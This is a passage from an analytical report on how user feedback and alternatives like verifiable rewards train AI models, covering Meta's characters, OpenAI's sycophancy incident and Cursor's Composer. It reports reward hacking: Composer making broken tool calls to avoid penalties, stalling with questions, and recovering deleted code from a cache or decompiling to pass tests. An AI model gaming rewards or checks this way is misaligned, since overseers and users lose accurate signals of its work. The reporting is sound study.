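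The live test before the release did not reveal the problem, because the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. A developer that trains a model on users' approval and then tests it for approval can easily miss this kind of fault. Meta's correlation of 0.95 has the same weakness, since it measures only how well the reward model predicts hearts.

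Large-scale use did help OpenAI discover its mistake. After two days of watching early use and feedback, the company could see that something was wrong. A developer with few users might have taken longer to notice, although it would also have harmed fewer people.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

The test with hearts covered one round of training. Nie and colleagues describe a process closer to a flywheel, with 15 successive versions of a model for AI characters, starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and the last eight after it.

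Meta filtered the users' chats for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates, and limited each character to 3% of the sample so that a few popular ones would not dominate. Paid annotators then read conversations and chose the more engaging of two responses, or chatted with characters and rated the responses as they went. Meta trained the main reward model on their choices. So the public contributed mainly conversations, and most of the judgments about what made a good response came from annotators.

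Meta did try using the public's own reactions as a training signal. It built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or react with a thumb up, and used them to help choose examples for fine-tuning. But it kept them out of reinforcement learning, because there they were too easy to exploit:

- Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and rewarded the final answer, so the models favoured long answers over questions.
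- Users often gave a thumb up at the end of a chat, when flattery and good wishes are common.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could score a response by recognising the type of chat.
- A reaction might reflect the user's mood or satisfaction earlier in the conversation.

After the launch, Meta tested each new version against the previous one for a week, usually on 10% of its traffic. It measured breadth, which is how regularly the average user engaged during the week, and depth, which is how much people engaged if they engaged at all. Seven of the eight versions showed gains, the largest of which were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

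These tests are good evidence that Meta's whole development process made the characters more engaging, but weaker evidence about the value of user data, because the versions also differed in other ways. Adding image generation on request raised breadth by 1.7%, and a new reinforcement learning method raised it by 1.5% in a separate test. Some of the fine-tuning examples also came from a much larger Llama model. Nie and colleagues attribute only part of the cumulative growth to model updates.

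The lifts also give some evidence for the last link in the flywheel, from a better product to more use. If an update raises use by 20% and returns to data are logarithmic, the extra conversations would improve the next model by only about a quarter as much as doubling the data would. Repeated updates could add up to more. But the people in these tests were choosing how much time to spend with Meta's characters, and the tests did not measure whether anyone switched from a rival.

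Version 12 was the exception. Breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Before its release, a reward model trained on user traffic had scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, far more than usual. A second reward model, trained on chats by Meta's own testers, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted version 12 to the first reward model, so that training had exploited the reward model's errors instead of improving the conversation. Emoji use had also risen sharply. They then aimed for a win rate of about 60% and treated anything above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions did better.

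The need to keep collecting new judgments limits how quickly a firm can turn data into improvement. Meta's reward models were reliable only on responses similar to those they had learned from, so the company had to take small steps and collect new judgments after each one. It would have had to do this even with more users.

### The cost to technical ability

Nie and colleagues compared version 7 with Llama 3 70B on standard tests. The figures are percentages.

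| Test | What it covers | Llama 3 70B | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 68.0 | 50.5 |
| MBPP | Short programming tasks | 86.0 | 66.6 |
| HumanEval | Writing functions in code | 80.5 | 77.4 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 46.7 | 39.3 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many academic subjects | 83.6 | 79.5 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 95.1 | 92.3 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 87.5 | 84.8 |

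The model got worse on all of these tests, most of all in mathematics and programming, even though Meta had mixed in some of Llama's original fine-tuning data to preserve its general abilities.

Version 7 came before the public launch, so the table shows what was lost by tuning a model for sociable conversation, not the effect of training on the public's chats. A developer could avoid much of this loss by keeping separate models for companionship and engineering, but then improving the companionship model would not improve the engineering model.

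Tuning for characters did improve instruction-following, which has wider uses. The share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 7.5% in version 7 and 5.8% in version 8. Annotators had tested the characters with awkward requests, marked the violations and rewritten bad responses. Most of this improvement came before the launch, so Meta achieved it with hired people, without a mass audience. The gain was also fairly specific to characters. On IFEval, which tests explicit instructions such as a required format, version 7 was still slightly worse than the model it came from.

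### How user data age

Conversations with a language model may lose value faster than search clicks do. A search engine can keep using an old click for as long as the page remains a good answer. But a language model writes one side of each conversation, so when the developer changes the model, old chats no longer show how people respond to what it now writes.

Nie and colleagues tested this by training two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from recent chats with the latest model and the other on prompts from chats with earlier versions. In a live test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth of engagement and 1.6% more breadth than the other. This is the clearest evidence in either Meta study that a continuing supply of users is valuable, because the two models differed mainly in their data.

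The fresh prompts were close to on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. They were not fully on-policy, because each prompt was a fixed piece of an earlier conversation and the model in training wrote only the next response. The older prompts may therefore have been worse more because their conversation history contained an outdated model's replies than because people wanted to talk about different things. If so, a developer could refresh old prompts by having its latest model rewrite those replies, although the user's next message might then no longer fit the new reply.

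Meta's reward models also did badly on new data. The table shows how often a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators about which of two responses was better. Random guessing would score 50%. Annotators judged finished conversations in static batches and chatted with the character in interactive ones.

| Type of data | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
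| Static | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| Interactive | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

The reward model did little better than chance on later interactive batches. A newer model, trained on all the data up to December, scored 66.9% on December's interactive batch. It still matched or slightly outperformed the September model on September's data.

The model's accuracy dropped on the first new batch in the table and then stayed about the same. This pattern doesn't fit a gradual change in preferences, which should have made accuracy lower in December than in October. The batches may have differed in other ways, such as which characters they included or which models wrote the responses. The labels also came from annotators, so the table can't be used to measure how quickly the public's own reactions go out of date.

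Separate evidence suggests that people's questions change over time. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site, reports that the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Yet one month's questions helped predict the next month's, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

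As data age, an early start becomes less of an advantage, but having more users today still helps. Suppose an established firm collects 100 units of data a year and data lose half their value each year. Its useful stock settles at 200 units. A newcomer that collects data at the same rate has three quarters as much after two years. If the newcomer collects only one unit a year, its stock settles at two, and the established firm keeps its hundredfold lead. A technical-only firm without general users resembles this second newcomer in how few everyday conversations it collects.

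### What people's written replies can teach

Heart and thumb ratings contain very little information. A written reply such as "Could you provide more details?" shows what was wrong with a response and how to fix it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that such replies are common in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. It classified 26.5% of users' messages as further attempts at a request with some feedback included, and only 1.25% as expressing praise or satisfaction.

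The researchers, from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, used these replies to improve Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When a user had asked for a change, the model revised the earlier response accordingly. The researchers then trained it to prefer the revision to the original. They also gave it a short summary of each user's tastes, drawn from that user's other conversations.

OpenAI's o3 model judged the results on conversations that the researchers had kept out of training. It preferred the Llama model's responses to ChatGPT's in 32.5% of comparisons before the training and 52.0% after. On following instructions, the share rose from 30.6% to 45.5%, so training on real conversations can improve more than tone. In a smaller test, ten people preferred the trained model to the original 72.6% of the time.

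Jin and colleagues also trained a model on responses that it had rewritten without seeing what the user said next. It scored 46.3%, about 70% of the way from the original model's score to that of the model trained with users' feedback. Most of the gain therefore came from training on real requests and better responses, and the feedback added the rest.

A second method used a reward model to choose among 64 responses to each request. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of instruction following, the win rate rose from 20.9% to 77.9%. But it also reached 77.0% when the reward model had no information about individual users. Other researchers had already released the reward model, so a firm could get nearly all of this improvement by using it with public conversations. Information about individual users helped much more with personalization, where it added 8.3 percentage points.

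Neither method needed a mass audience. The training on users' feedback used conversations from 1,268 people, and it worked better with data from many people than with the same amount from ten. The data did have to be selected carefully. The first method gained 23.4 points on the researchers' user-based test with a filter that removed poor examples, but only 2.5 without it. Even a firm with a billion users has to separate useful corrections from confused or harmful ones, and a reward model that does this well may help it more than another million conversations.

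Jin and colleagues also report a gain in reasoning that seems to directly support a technical flywheel. The average score on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, rose from 26.3% to 33.1%, although the training conversations were only about mathematics.

But the researchers simulated the users in this experiment because they knew of no public collection of real conversations about complex reasoning. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems from a data set in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. They then generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", and the model revised the solution in response.

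The result shows that a model can learn from being told where it went wrong, even if nobody supplies the right answer. The experiment did not test whether ordinary users can find the faulty step, because the simulated users' accurate comments came from careful human marking. The researchers also did not report a control in which the model tried each problem again without a hint, so the gain may come partly from the second attempt. A technical-only firm could run the same experiment, since the data set is public.

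### Learning what users tend to ask

*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested what a developer gains by training on the questions people ask in Chatbot Arena. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from the AI company Cohere for the same number of steps. Arena data made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the three training sets, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and texts in many languages.

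They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the same website, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Going from 30% to 70% added much less than the first 30% had. That looks like diminishing returns, although the amount of other training data fell as the share of Arena data rose.

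On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, scores fell from 66.5% without Arena data to 64.4% and 65.9% with it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* takes this as a sign that the gains were specific to Chatbot Arena, but that may understate them. ArenaHard includes demanding problems, and Arena's visitors are disproportionately developers, so a higher ArenaHard score could reflect real skill at answering developers' questions. MMLU mainly tests knowledge that a model acquires in pretraining, so a short round of fine-tuning would probably not raise the score, whatever the data. Still, the experiment gives no reason to expect a gain on technical problems unlike the ones visitors ask.

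OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of this data, 68 times as much as a group of leading academic and non-profit laboratories. This was partly because some firms entered more models, and each model brings in prompts. When the researchers entered three models instead of one, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A firm can therefore obtain the public's questions without a popular assistant of its own, if a third party runs such a site and lets the firm take part. Whether a technical-only firm could join would depend on whether its restriction covers anonymous tests with the public.

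### Which abilities have improved

Live tests with the public show that conversation data can make an assistant warmer and more engaging. Experiments on smaller models show that it can also improve personalization, instruction following, and answers to the kinds of questions people often ask. These gains are valuable in a general assistant, and better instruction following is useful to engineers too. But the experiments with public data suggest that a firm can get much of the improvement in instruction following from a modest number of conversations.

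None of these studies shows that training on the public's everyday conversations makes a model better at mathematics, science or engineering. The only large gain in reasoning came from simulated users. OpenAI says that users' content improves its models' general capabilities, and it is better placed than outsiders to know, but its explanation for users includes no measurements.

The published experiments may understate what the largest firms can do. They used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and Meta was trying to make its characters engaging, so it had little reason to look for technical lessons. A developer with a billion users could search their chats for the small fraction in which someone knowledgeable explains why a calculation failed or reports that a repair worked. If one chat in 10,000 were like this, collecting a million would take ten billion conversations, which is feasible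 for ChatGPT and very few others. A technical-only firm would have far fewer conversations to search, but a much larger share would be worth keeping.

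## What feedback do engineers and scientists supply?

Engineers who use AI at work supply feedback as a by-product of the job. A programmer may accept a suggested line of code, delete it an hour later or paste in an error message, and the tool's developer can learn something about the suggestion from each of these actions. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described in detail how it retrains two AI systems on such behaviour. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and has since renamed the editor Grok Build, as Smith reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (2026). Until that summer, Cursor's own models were only for software engineering, so it resembled a technical-only firm with many users.

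### Learning when to suggest code

Cursor Tab tries to predict a programmer's next edit. Whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model may show a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reported that the model was handling more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers give feedback on every suggestion they see, even if they just ignore it and keep typing, whereas users of Meta AI leave a heart on about one message in a thousand.

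Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, used a separate filter for this. The filter scored each suggestion using 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself with a policy gradient, a method of reinforcement learning.

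In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

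The policy gradient theorem shows how to change the model's parameters, θ, to raise its average reward, J:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇log π(a | s)]

Here s is the state of the code, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model chooses that action. E means an average over actions chosen by the current model. After Cursor updates the model, the old responses no longer give that average, so the next step needs on-policy data, which comes from the updated model's own actions. Cursor gets this data by releasing the model to users and collecting their responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

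The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303. Unwanted suggestions would fall from 700 to 487, which would make the tool much less annoying but is weak evidence that the model got better at programming.

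### Retraining Composer on live use

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. Given a request, it searches a company's code, edits files and runs commands until it considers the job done. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle with five steps:

1. The editor records how people respond to the current version's work.
2. Cursor gathers billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from these interactions and turns them into rewards.
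3. It updates the model with these rewards.
4. It runs the new version through its test suites to check that nothing important has got worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

Each training cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version being trained. In a live comparison with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and the delay before a response was 10.3% shorter.

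Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of users, the length of the test or any margins of error, so the two smaller effects are hard to judge. Frequent releases also don't necessarily mean rapid improvement. A week fits 33 cycles, so if the gain in persistent edits took a week, each cycle contributed less than 0.1% on average.

Cursor can detect dissatisfaction without asking for a rating. When it tests changes to the software around its models, it has a language model read users' replies, according to Cursor's *Continually improving agent harness*. Moving on to the next feature probably means the user is satisfied, and pasting in a stack trace (the record of where a program failed) probably means the opposite. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company All Hands AI take a similar approach in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025). They collect ratings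 from people who use AI agents, train a model to predict satisfaction, and combine its predictions with the real ratings to compare agent designs.

Composer learned to exploit its rewards in two ways. Cursor had originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. Meta's assistant, by contrast, asked fewer questions after training on hearts. Neither reward reliably reflected whether a question was needed.

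Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and will complain. That is convincing for faults that users can see, but an edit with a subtle bug will persist, and count as a success, until somebody finds the bug.

### How much comes from live use

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose model from the Chinese developer Moonshot that anyone can download. The Cursor research team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining on a large collection of text, most of it code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved in Cursor's own software.

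| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

On CursorBench, Cursor's internal test, Composer 2 scored 25 percentage points higher than Kimi, the Moonshot model it was built on. The gains on the two public tests were smaller, and on one of them, SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot had reported a score of 73.0% for Kimi, almost the same as Composer 2's. Part of Composer 2's advantage may therefore come from being trained in the software that Cursor used for the tests.

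A 25-point rise in solved tasks and a 2.28% rise in persistent edits are on different scales, so nobody can calculate exactly how much each source of improvement contributed. But the sizes suggest that Cursor got most of Composer's ability from the base model and simulated training, and that live use refined it.

Simulated training still depends on knowing what programmers want. Cursor chose the tasks to reflect the most common uses of its product. It built its own test, CursorBench, from real sessions of its engineers, whose requests are much vaguer than those in public tests. The median request has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench.

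In one CursorBench task, an engineer pastes a few lines of garbled chat output and asks how common the problem is in 954 files. The agent has to work out what counts as the fault, including a variant the engineer hasn't described, and write a program that finds every case without counting normal output. A technical-only firm could collect tasks like this from its own staff before it had any customers.

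Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi model as the previous version and trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. About 85% of the total computing power went into Cursor's own training, according to the newsletter handyai's *Model Drop*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on the coding agent index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 65, each at a very high reasoning setting and in its developer's own coding tool. The average task cost $0.44 with the fast version of Composer 2.5 and $4.14 with Opus.

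A specialist model thus came within four points of the leading general models at about a tenth of Opus's cost. This is encouraging for technical-only firms, but Cursor could not have achieved it so cheaply if Moonshot had kept Kimi private.

### Coding data in a general model

In April 2026, SpaceX got the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and it completed the purchase on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Semafor's *SpaceX wins big with Cursor* argued that Cursor's data would help SpaceX compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, since SpaceX's Grok models had lagged in coding. When Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, it expected a major leap from SpaceX's chips and "our combined data and training techniques". The price also covered Cursor's subscribers, staff and software, so it isn't a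 measure of what the data alone were worth.

The two companies released Grok 4.5 in July. Its training data included trillions of tokens recording how people and agents worked with code and software tools, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. Cursor had trained Composer 2.5 as a coding specialist, but for Grok 4.5 it added scientific problems, research papers and other office work. It also offered the model for finance and legal tasks. A firm's engineering users can evidently supply training data for a general product later, which matters for any restriction that covers a firm's products but not its data.

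Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk, who runs SpaceX, called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", comparing it to what had until recently been Anthropic's top model family. Grok 4.5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on several tests in SpaceX's published results. It is unclear how much Cursor's data contributed, because the companies did not publish results for a version trained without that data. Cursor left its own benchmark out of the announcement's main comparison because it had accidentally included an earlier copy of its codebase in the training data.

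SpaceX's purchase of Cursor put some of the editor's user base at risk, because many programmers use Cursor to reach other companies' models. In August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would withdraw its models, proposing 12 November as the date, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. OpenAI later extended access without giving a new end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). If programmers leave when a supplier withdraws, Cursor loses their feedback as well as their subscriptions.

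Firms that make general assistants also collect feedback directly from engineers, for instance through personal accounts for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says that general models working inside Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code have captured the coding market. A firm that serves only technical users can therefore improve its model with feedback from its own programmers and still receive less programming data than a rival that also serves the public.

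### Fewer and slower signals in the laboratory

A product for scientists could learn much as Composer does. A scientist who runs an experiment that an agent proposed has accepted a suggestion, and the measurement shows whether the suggestion was good. But the product would get far less feedback. If 50 engineers at a chipmaker each ran two experiments a week on an agent's advice, they would produce 5,200 results a year, which is the number of requests Cursor Tab handles in just over a second.

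Experiments are also slow. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, while a new material may take weeks to make and test. Laboratory work is therefore closer to credit scoring, one of Hagiu's examples of a naturally weak loop, than to web search. But each result contains more information than a press of the Tab key. A measurement of how well a material conducts heat shows how far the design missed its target, and it does not depend on whether the engineer liked the proposal.

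Software may be moving in this direction too. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between messages, so users would give feedback less often, but it would be clearer because they would be judging a finished job. Smith describes verification as the growing bottleneck in software development now that many agents can work in parallel. If people check a smaller share of the agents' work, each task will yield less human feedback, and automatic tests will matter more.

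Cursor is also exploring ways to adapt Composer to particular organisations. This is a form of within-user learning, and a laboratory product could similarly adapt to one chipmaker's equipment and habits.

### What each signal teaches about people

Jackson and colleagues write that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A developer can copy a programmer's files and tools almost exactly, but any model of the programmer will contain errors. They see this as the main attraction of training on live use, where real people replace the imperfect simulation. For a firm that wants to avoid models of people, it is a reason for caution, because the information that live use adds to a good simulation is largely about people.

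The signals differ a good deal in how much they reveal about people. The table lists them roughly from least to most revealing.

| Signal | What the developer observes | What a model can learn about people from it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed test | The code does what a written check requires | Very little, beyond what the test's author wanted |
| Persistent edit | The programmer left the code in place | What programmers accept, and what they overlook |
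| Correction | The programmer changed the code | One person's aims and tastes, mixed with facts about correct code |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | The programmer complained or reported an error | What frustrates people and how they express it |
| Rating | The user approved or disapproved | What wins approval, whether or not the work is good |

Corrections are the hardest feedback to classify. Replacing a wrong unit in a formula is almost entirely about physics, while renaming a variable is mostly about taste. Follow-ups are also mixed, since an engineer may paste a stack trace, which contains facts about the computer, below a remark that reveals something about the engineer.

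Accepted Tab suggestions are more like the ratings than like technical feedback, because the programmer accepts the code before running it. Acceptance therefore shows that the code looked right. Jackson and colleagues presume that Tab has learned to estimate internally how likely a person is to accept each suggestion. Such an estimate is a narrow human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense. It covers what people do next in a code editor, and knowing that someone will accept a closing bracket, for example, is of little use for manipulating them.

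Composer reads requests and complaints in ordinary language, and its training rewards it for satisfying people, so it has more opportunity to learn how to make poor work look acceptable. Checking whether its edits stay in the code gives some protection, because a programmer who finds a fault a week later will probably remove the code. It doesn't protect against faults the programmer never notices.

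Tests have a weakness too, because a model can pass them without doing the intended work. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor gave the model codebases from which an agent had deleted a feature, and rewarded it for rebuilding the feature so that the tests passed. In one case the model reconstructed a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another it decompiled a program to recover an interface it was supposed to work out for itself. Cursor discovered this by using other AI agents to monitor the model. Such exploits are a nuisance, but they don't require the model to know anything about its overseers.

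### What a ban on human models would cost

A restriction that covers only products would let a technical-only firm use every signal in the table. A strict ban on modelling humans would leave little more than tests and physical measurements. It would rule out Tab's training, because the model is trained to predict what a person will do and is rewarded when that person accepts its prediction.

An intermediate rule would let users' reports determine the training tasks but keep users' reactions out of the reward. Suppose an engineer writes angrily that a program still crashes on empty files, and pastes in the stack trace. The firm could reproduce the crash, discard the message, write a test with an empty file, and train the model to pass it. The model would then learn to fix the bug without learning what angers engineers. The firm could treat a correction the same way if a test can confirm that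 the new code is better. The choice of tasks would still reveal something about what people need, as the description of Kumar and Garrabrant's transit network does, but far less than training on approval would.

Judging by Cursor's figures, a firm that accepted this rule would give up modest gains. It could still reduce delay without human judgment, because a computer can time a response, and Cursor already penalises unnecessary length and effort in simulated training. The firm would lose the changes of two or three percent in persistent edits and dissatisfied follow-ups. These figures may understate the loss, since they come from one early test and Cursor has continued to develop the method.

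The firm's model would also be somewhat less pleasant to work with. In simulated training, Cursor's researchers add rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. A firm could write many of these preferences down as fixed rules, much as engineering companies keep style guides, without training a model to predict anyone's reaction. Fixed rules would help less in judging when a person wants a brief answer or a full explanation.

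The loss would probably be greatest for vague requests. A test can show that a program works, but several designs may pass, and only the person who asked knows which one they had in mind. Without a model of what people usually mean, the agent needs a fuller description. Requests in the public coding tests are three to eight times as long as those Cursor's engineers write. A chipmaker that already specifies temperatures, materials and tolerances might barely notice having to write more, but a programmer used to pasting in an error and typing "fix this" would notice at once and could easily switch to a rival's tool.

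## What can replace data from users?

A technical-only firm can replace most of what users contribute to training on tasks where a computer can check the work. It can build some replacements itself or buy them on an open market. Others come from firms that run general assistants, and those firms can cut off the supply.

### Verifiable rewards

Verifiable rewards work best in mathematics, because a program called a proof assistant can check a proof completely. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a developer states a theorem in a formal language and then trains a model in a loop:

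1. The model writes several attempts at a proof.
2. Lean checks every step of each attempt.
3. An attempt that passes earns a reward of 1, and one that fails earns 0.
4. Training makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely.
5. The updated model tries again or moves on to another theorem.

In software, a test suite can check a model's attempts as Lean checks proofs. The data are always on-policy because the model being trained has just written the attempts. To get on-policy data from its users, Cursor has to release a new model and wait for programmers to react, while a developer with a proof checker only has to wait for its own computers.

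The model learns nothing from problems that are far too easy or too hard. A common method scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the average for that problem. If the model succeeds with probability p, a passing attempt is 1 − p above the average and a failing one is p below it. The average squared size of the signal is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is largest when the model succeeds half the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing any successes. Developers therefore need problems of gradually increasing difficulty, such as special cases of a hard theorem. They also need a model that is already right occasionally, an ability it gets from pretraining.

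Computers can check mathematical proofs in a way that user ratings cannot, and by late 2026 machine-checked proofs had reached famous problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October, some with certificates in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to more than 250,000 pages and comes with millions of lines of Lean code, according to Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. A referee reading 100 pages every working day would need about ten years to finish it.

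*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), describes how the company's research system proved the conjecture, which concerns polynomials whose value depends on a string of bits and stays between 0 and 1. The conjecture says that some bit always has an influence (the average change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips) of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the polynomial's value and d is its degree. It follows that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run and later improved the result twice, and that the proof checker Lean accepted the final version.

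PSI discloses that the system ran a non-public Anthropic model, but not how Anthropic trained it. Lean verified the proof, but a correct proof doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from verifiable rewards and how much from pretraining, paid experts or users' chats. The same uncertainty applies to any proof from OpenAI or Anthropic, since both firms run general assistants. Harmonic's Aristotle is better evidence of what a technical-only firm can do, although the Olympiad problems it solved in 2025 are much easier than these conjectures.

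The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what they intended. Lean also doesn't measure whether anyone can follow the argument. Aaronson recounts that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found OpenAI's paper so badly written that it was impossible to read without AI help. Outside mathematics, the checks are weaker. A simulator can score a design for cooling a chip, but the model may learn to exploit places where the simulator's equations are wrong, and only a slow measurement on a real chip would reveal the error.

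### Paid experts and training environments

A firm can pay people to supply the tasks and checks that it doesn't get from users. Suppose it hires an engineer to turn a chip-cooling problem into a training environment, a simulated workplace where an AI agent can practise. The engineer would provide the chip's layout, the simulation software, a request, and a program that scores the finished design.

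Such an environment stays useful for longer than a conversation, because each later version of the model can attempt the cooling problem again. The problem stops being useful only once the model nearly always solves it, when p(1 − p) approaches zero.

Building environments for a narrow subject can be affordable. If an engineer charges $150 an hour and needs six hours for each environment, 10,000 of them would cost $9 million, or 7.5% of the $120 million that Harmonic raised in one round. The hourly rate and hours are only illustrative, and an environment that needs a new simulator or laboratory measurements could cost far more.

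Paying people is also no sign of weakness, since even Meta relied mainly on hired annotators to judge its AI characters.

The Mercatus Center's 2025 working paper argues that the number of users matters less as a model becomes more specialised, because the data's quality and fit to the task then matter more than their quantity. Its hypothetical example is a facial recognition system for a large American city, which would learn more from 100,000 varied faces than from a million faces of one race or gender. The reasoning applies well to chip design, where a thousand good cooling problems are more useful than a million holiday plans.

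The Mercatus Center also points out that data owners have reason to sell to both large and small firms. That helps a technical-only firm catch up, but makes it hard for the firm to get ahead with purchased data, because OpenAI can buy the same environments and commission many more.

Purchased tasks may also be too precisely specified. An expert who writes an automatic check must first decide exactly what counts as success, and will tend to include that in the request. A model trained only on such requests may do badly with short, vague ones like those Cursor's engineers write.

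### AI judges and simulated users

Where no automatic check exists, a firm can use an AI model to judge responses. The judge usually scores each response against a rubric, a written list of what a good response should contain. The scores serve as the reward. This is much cheaper than paying an engineer to read every response.

A judge can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose its scores correlate at 0.7 with those an experienced engineer would give, and both sets follow a bell curve. A firm that uses this judge to pick the best of many responses gets 70% of the improvement it would get if the engineer picked. Using the judge to train a model is riskier, because the model changes in response to the judge and may start to write responses for which the correlation no longer holds. Something like this happened with version 12 of Meta's characters.

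Some developers use a rival's model as the judge. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against rubrics, so that Claude in effect served as DeepSeek's reward model. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Zhipu, another Chinese developer, used Claude to score and filter training data and to write tasks, solutions and tests. These tasks make up much of the work that a firm would otherwise pay experts to do.

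AI models can also simulate users. Anthropic found that Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, had Claude write both sides of conversations between a developer and a model. A technical-only firm could simulate engineers this way and train its agent on as many conversations as it could afford to generate.

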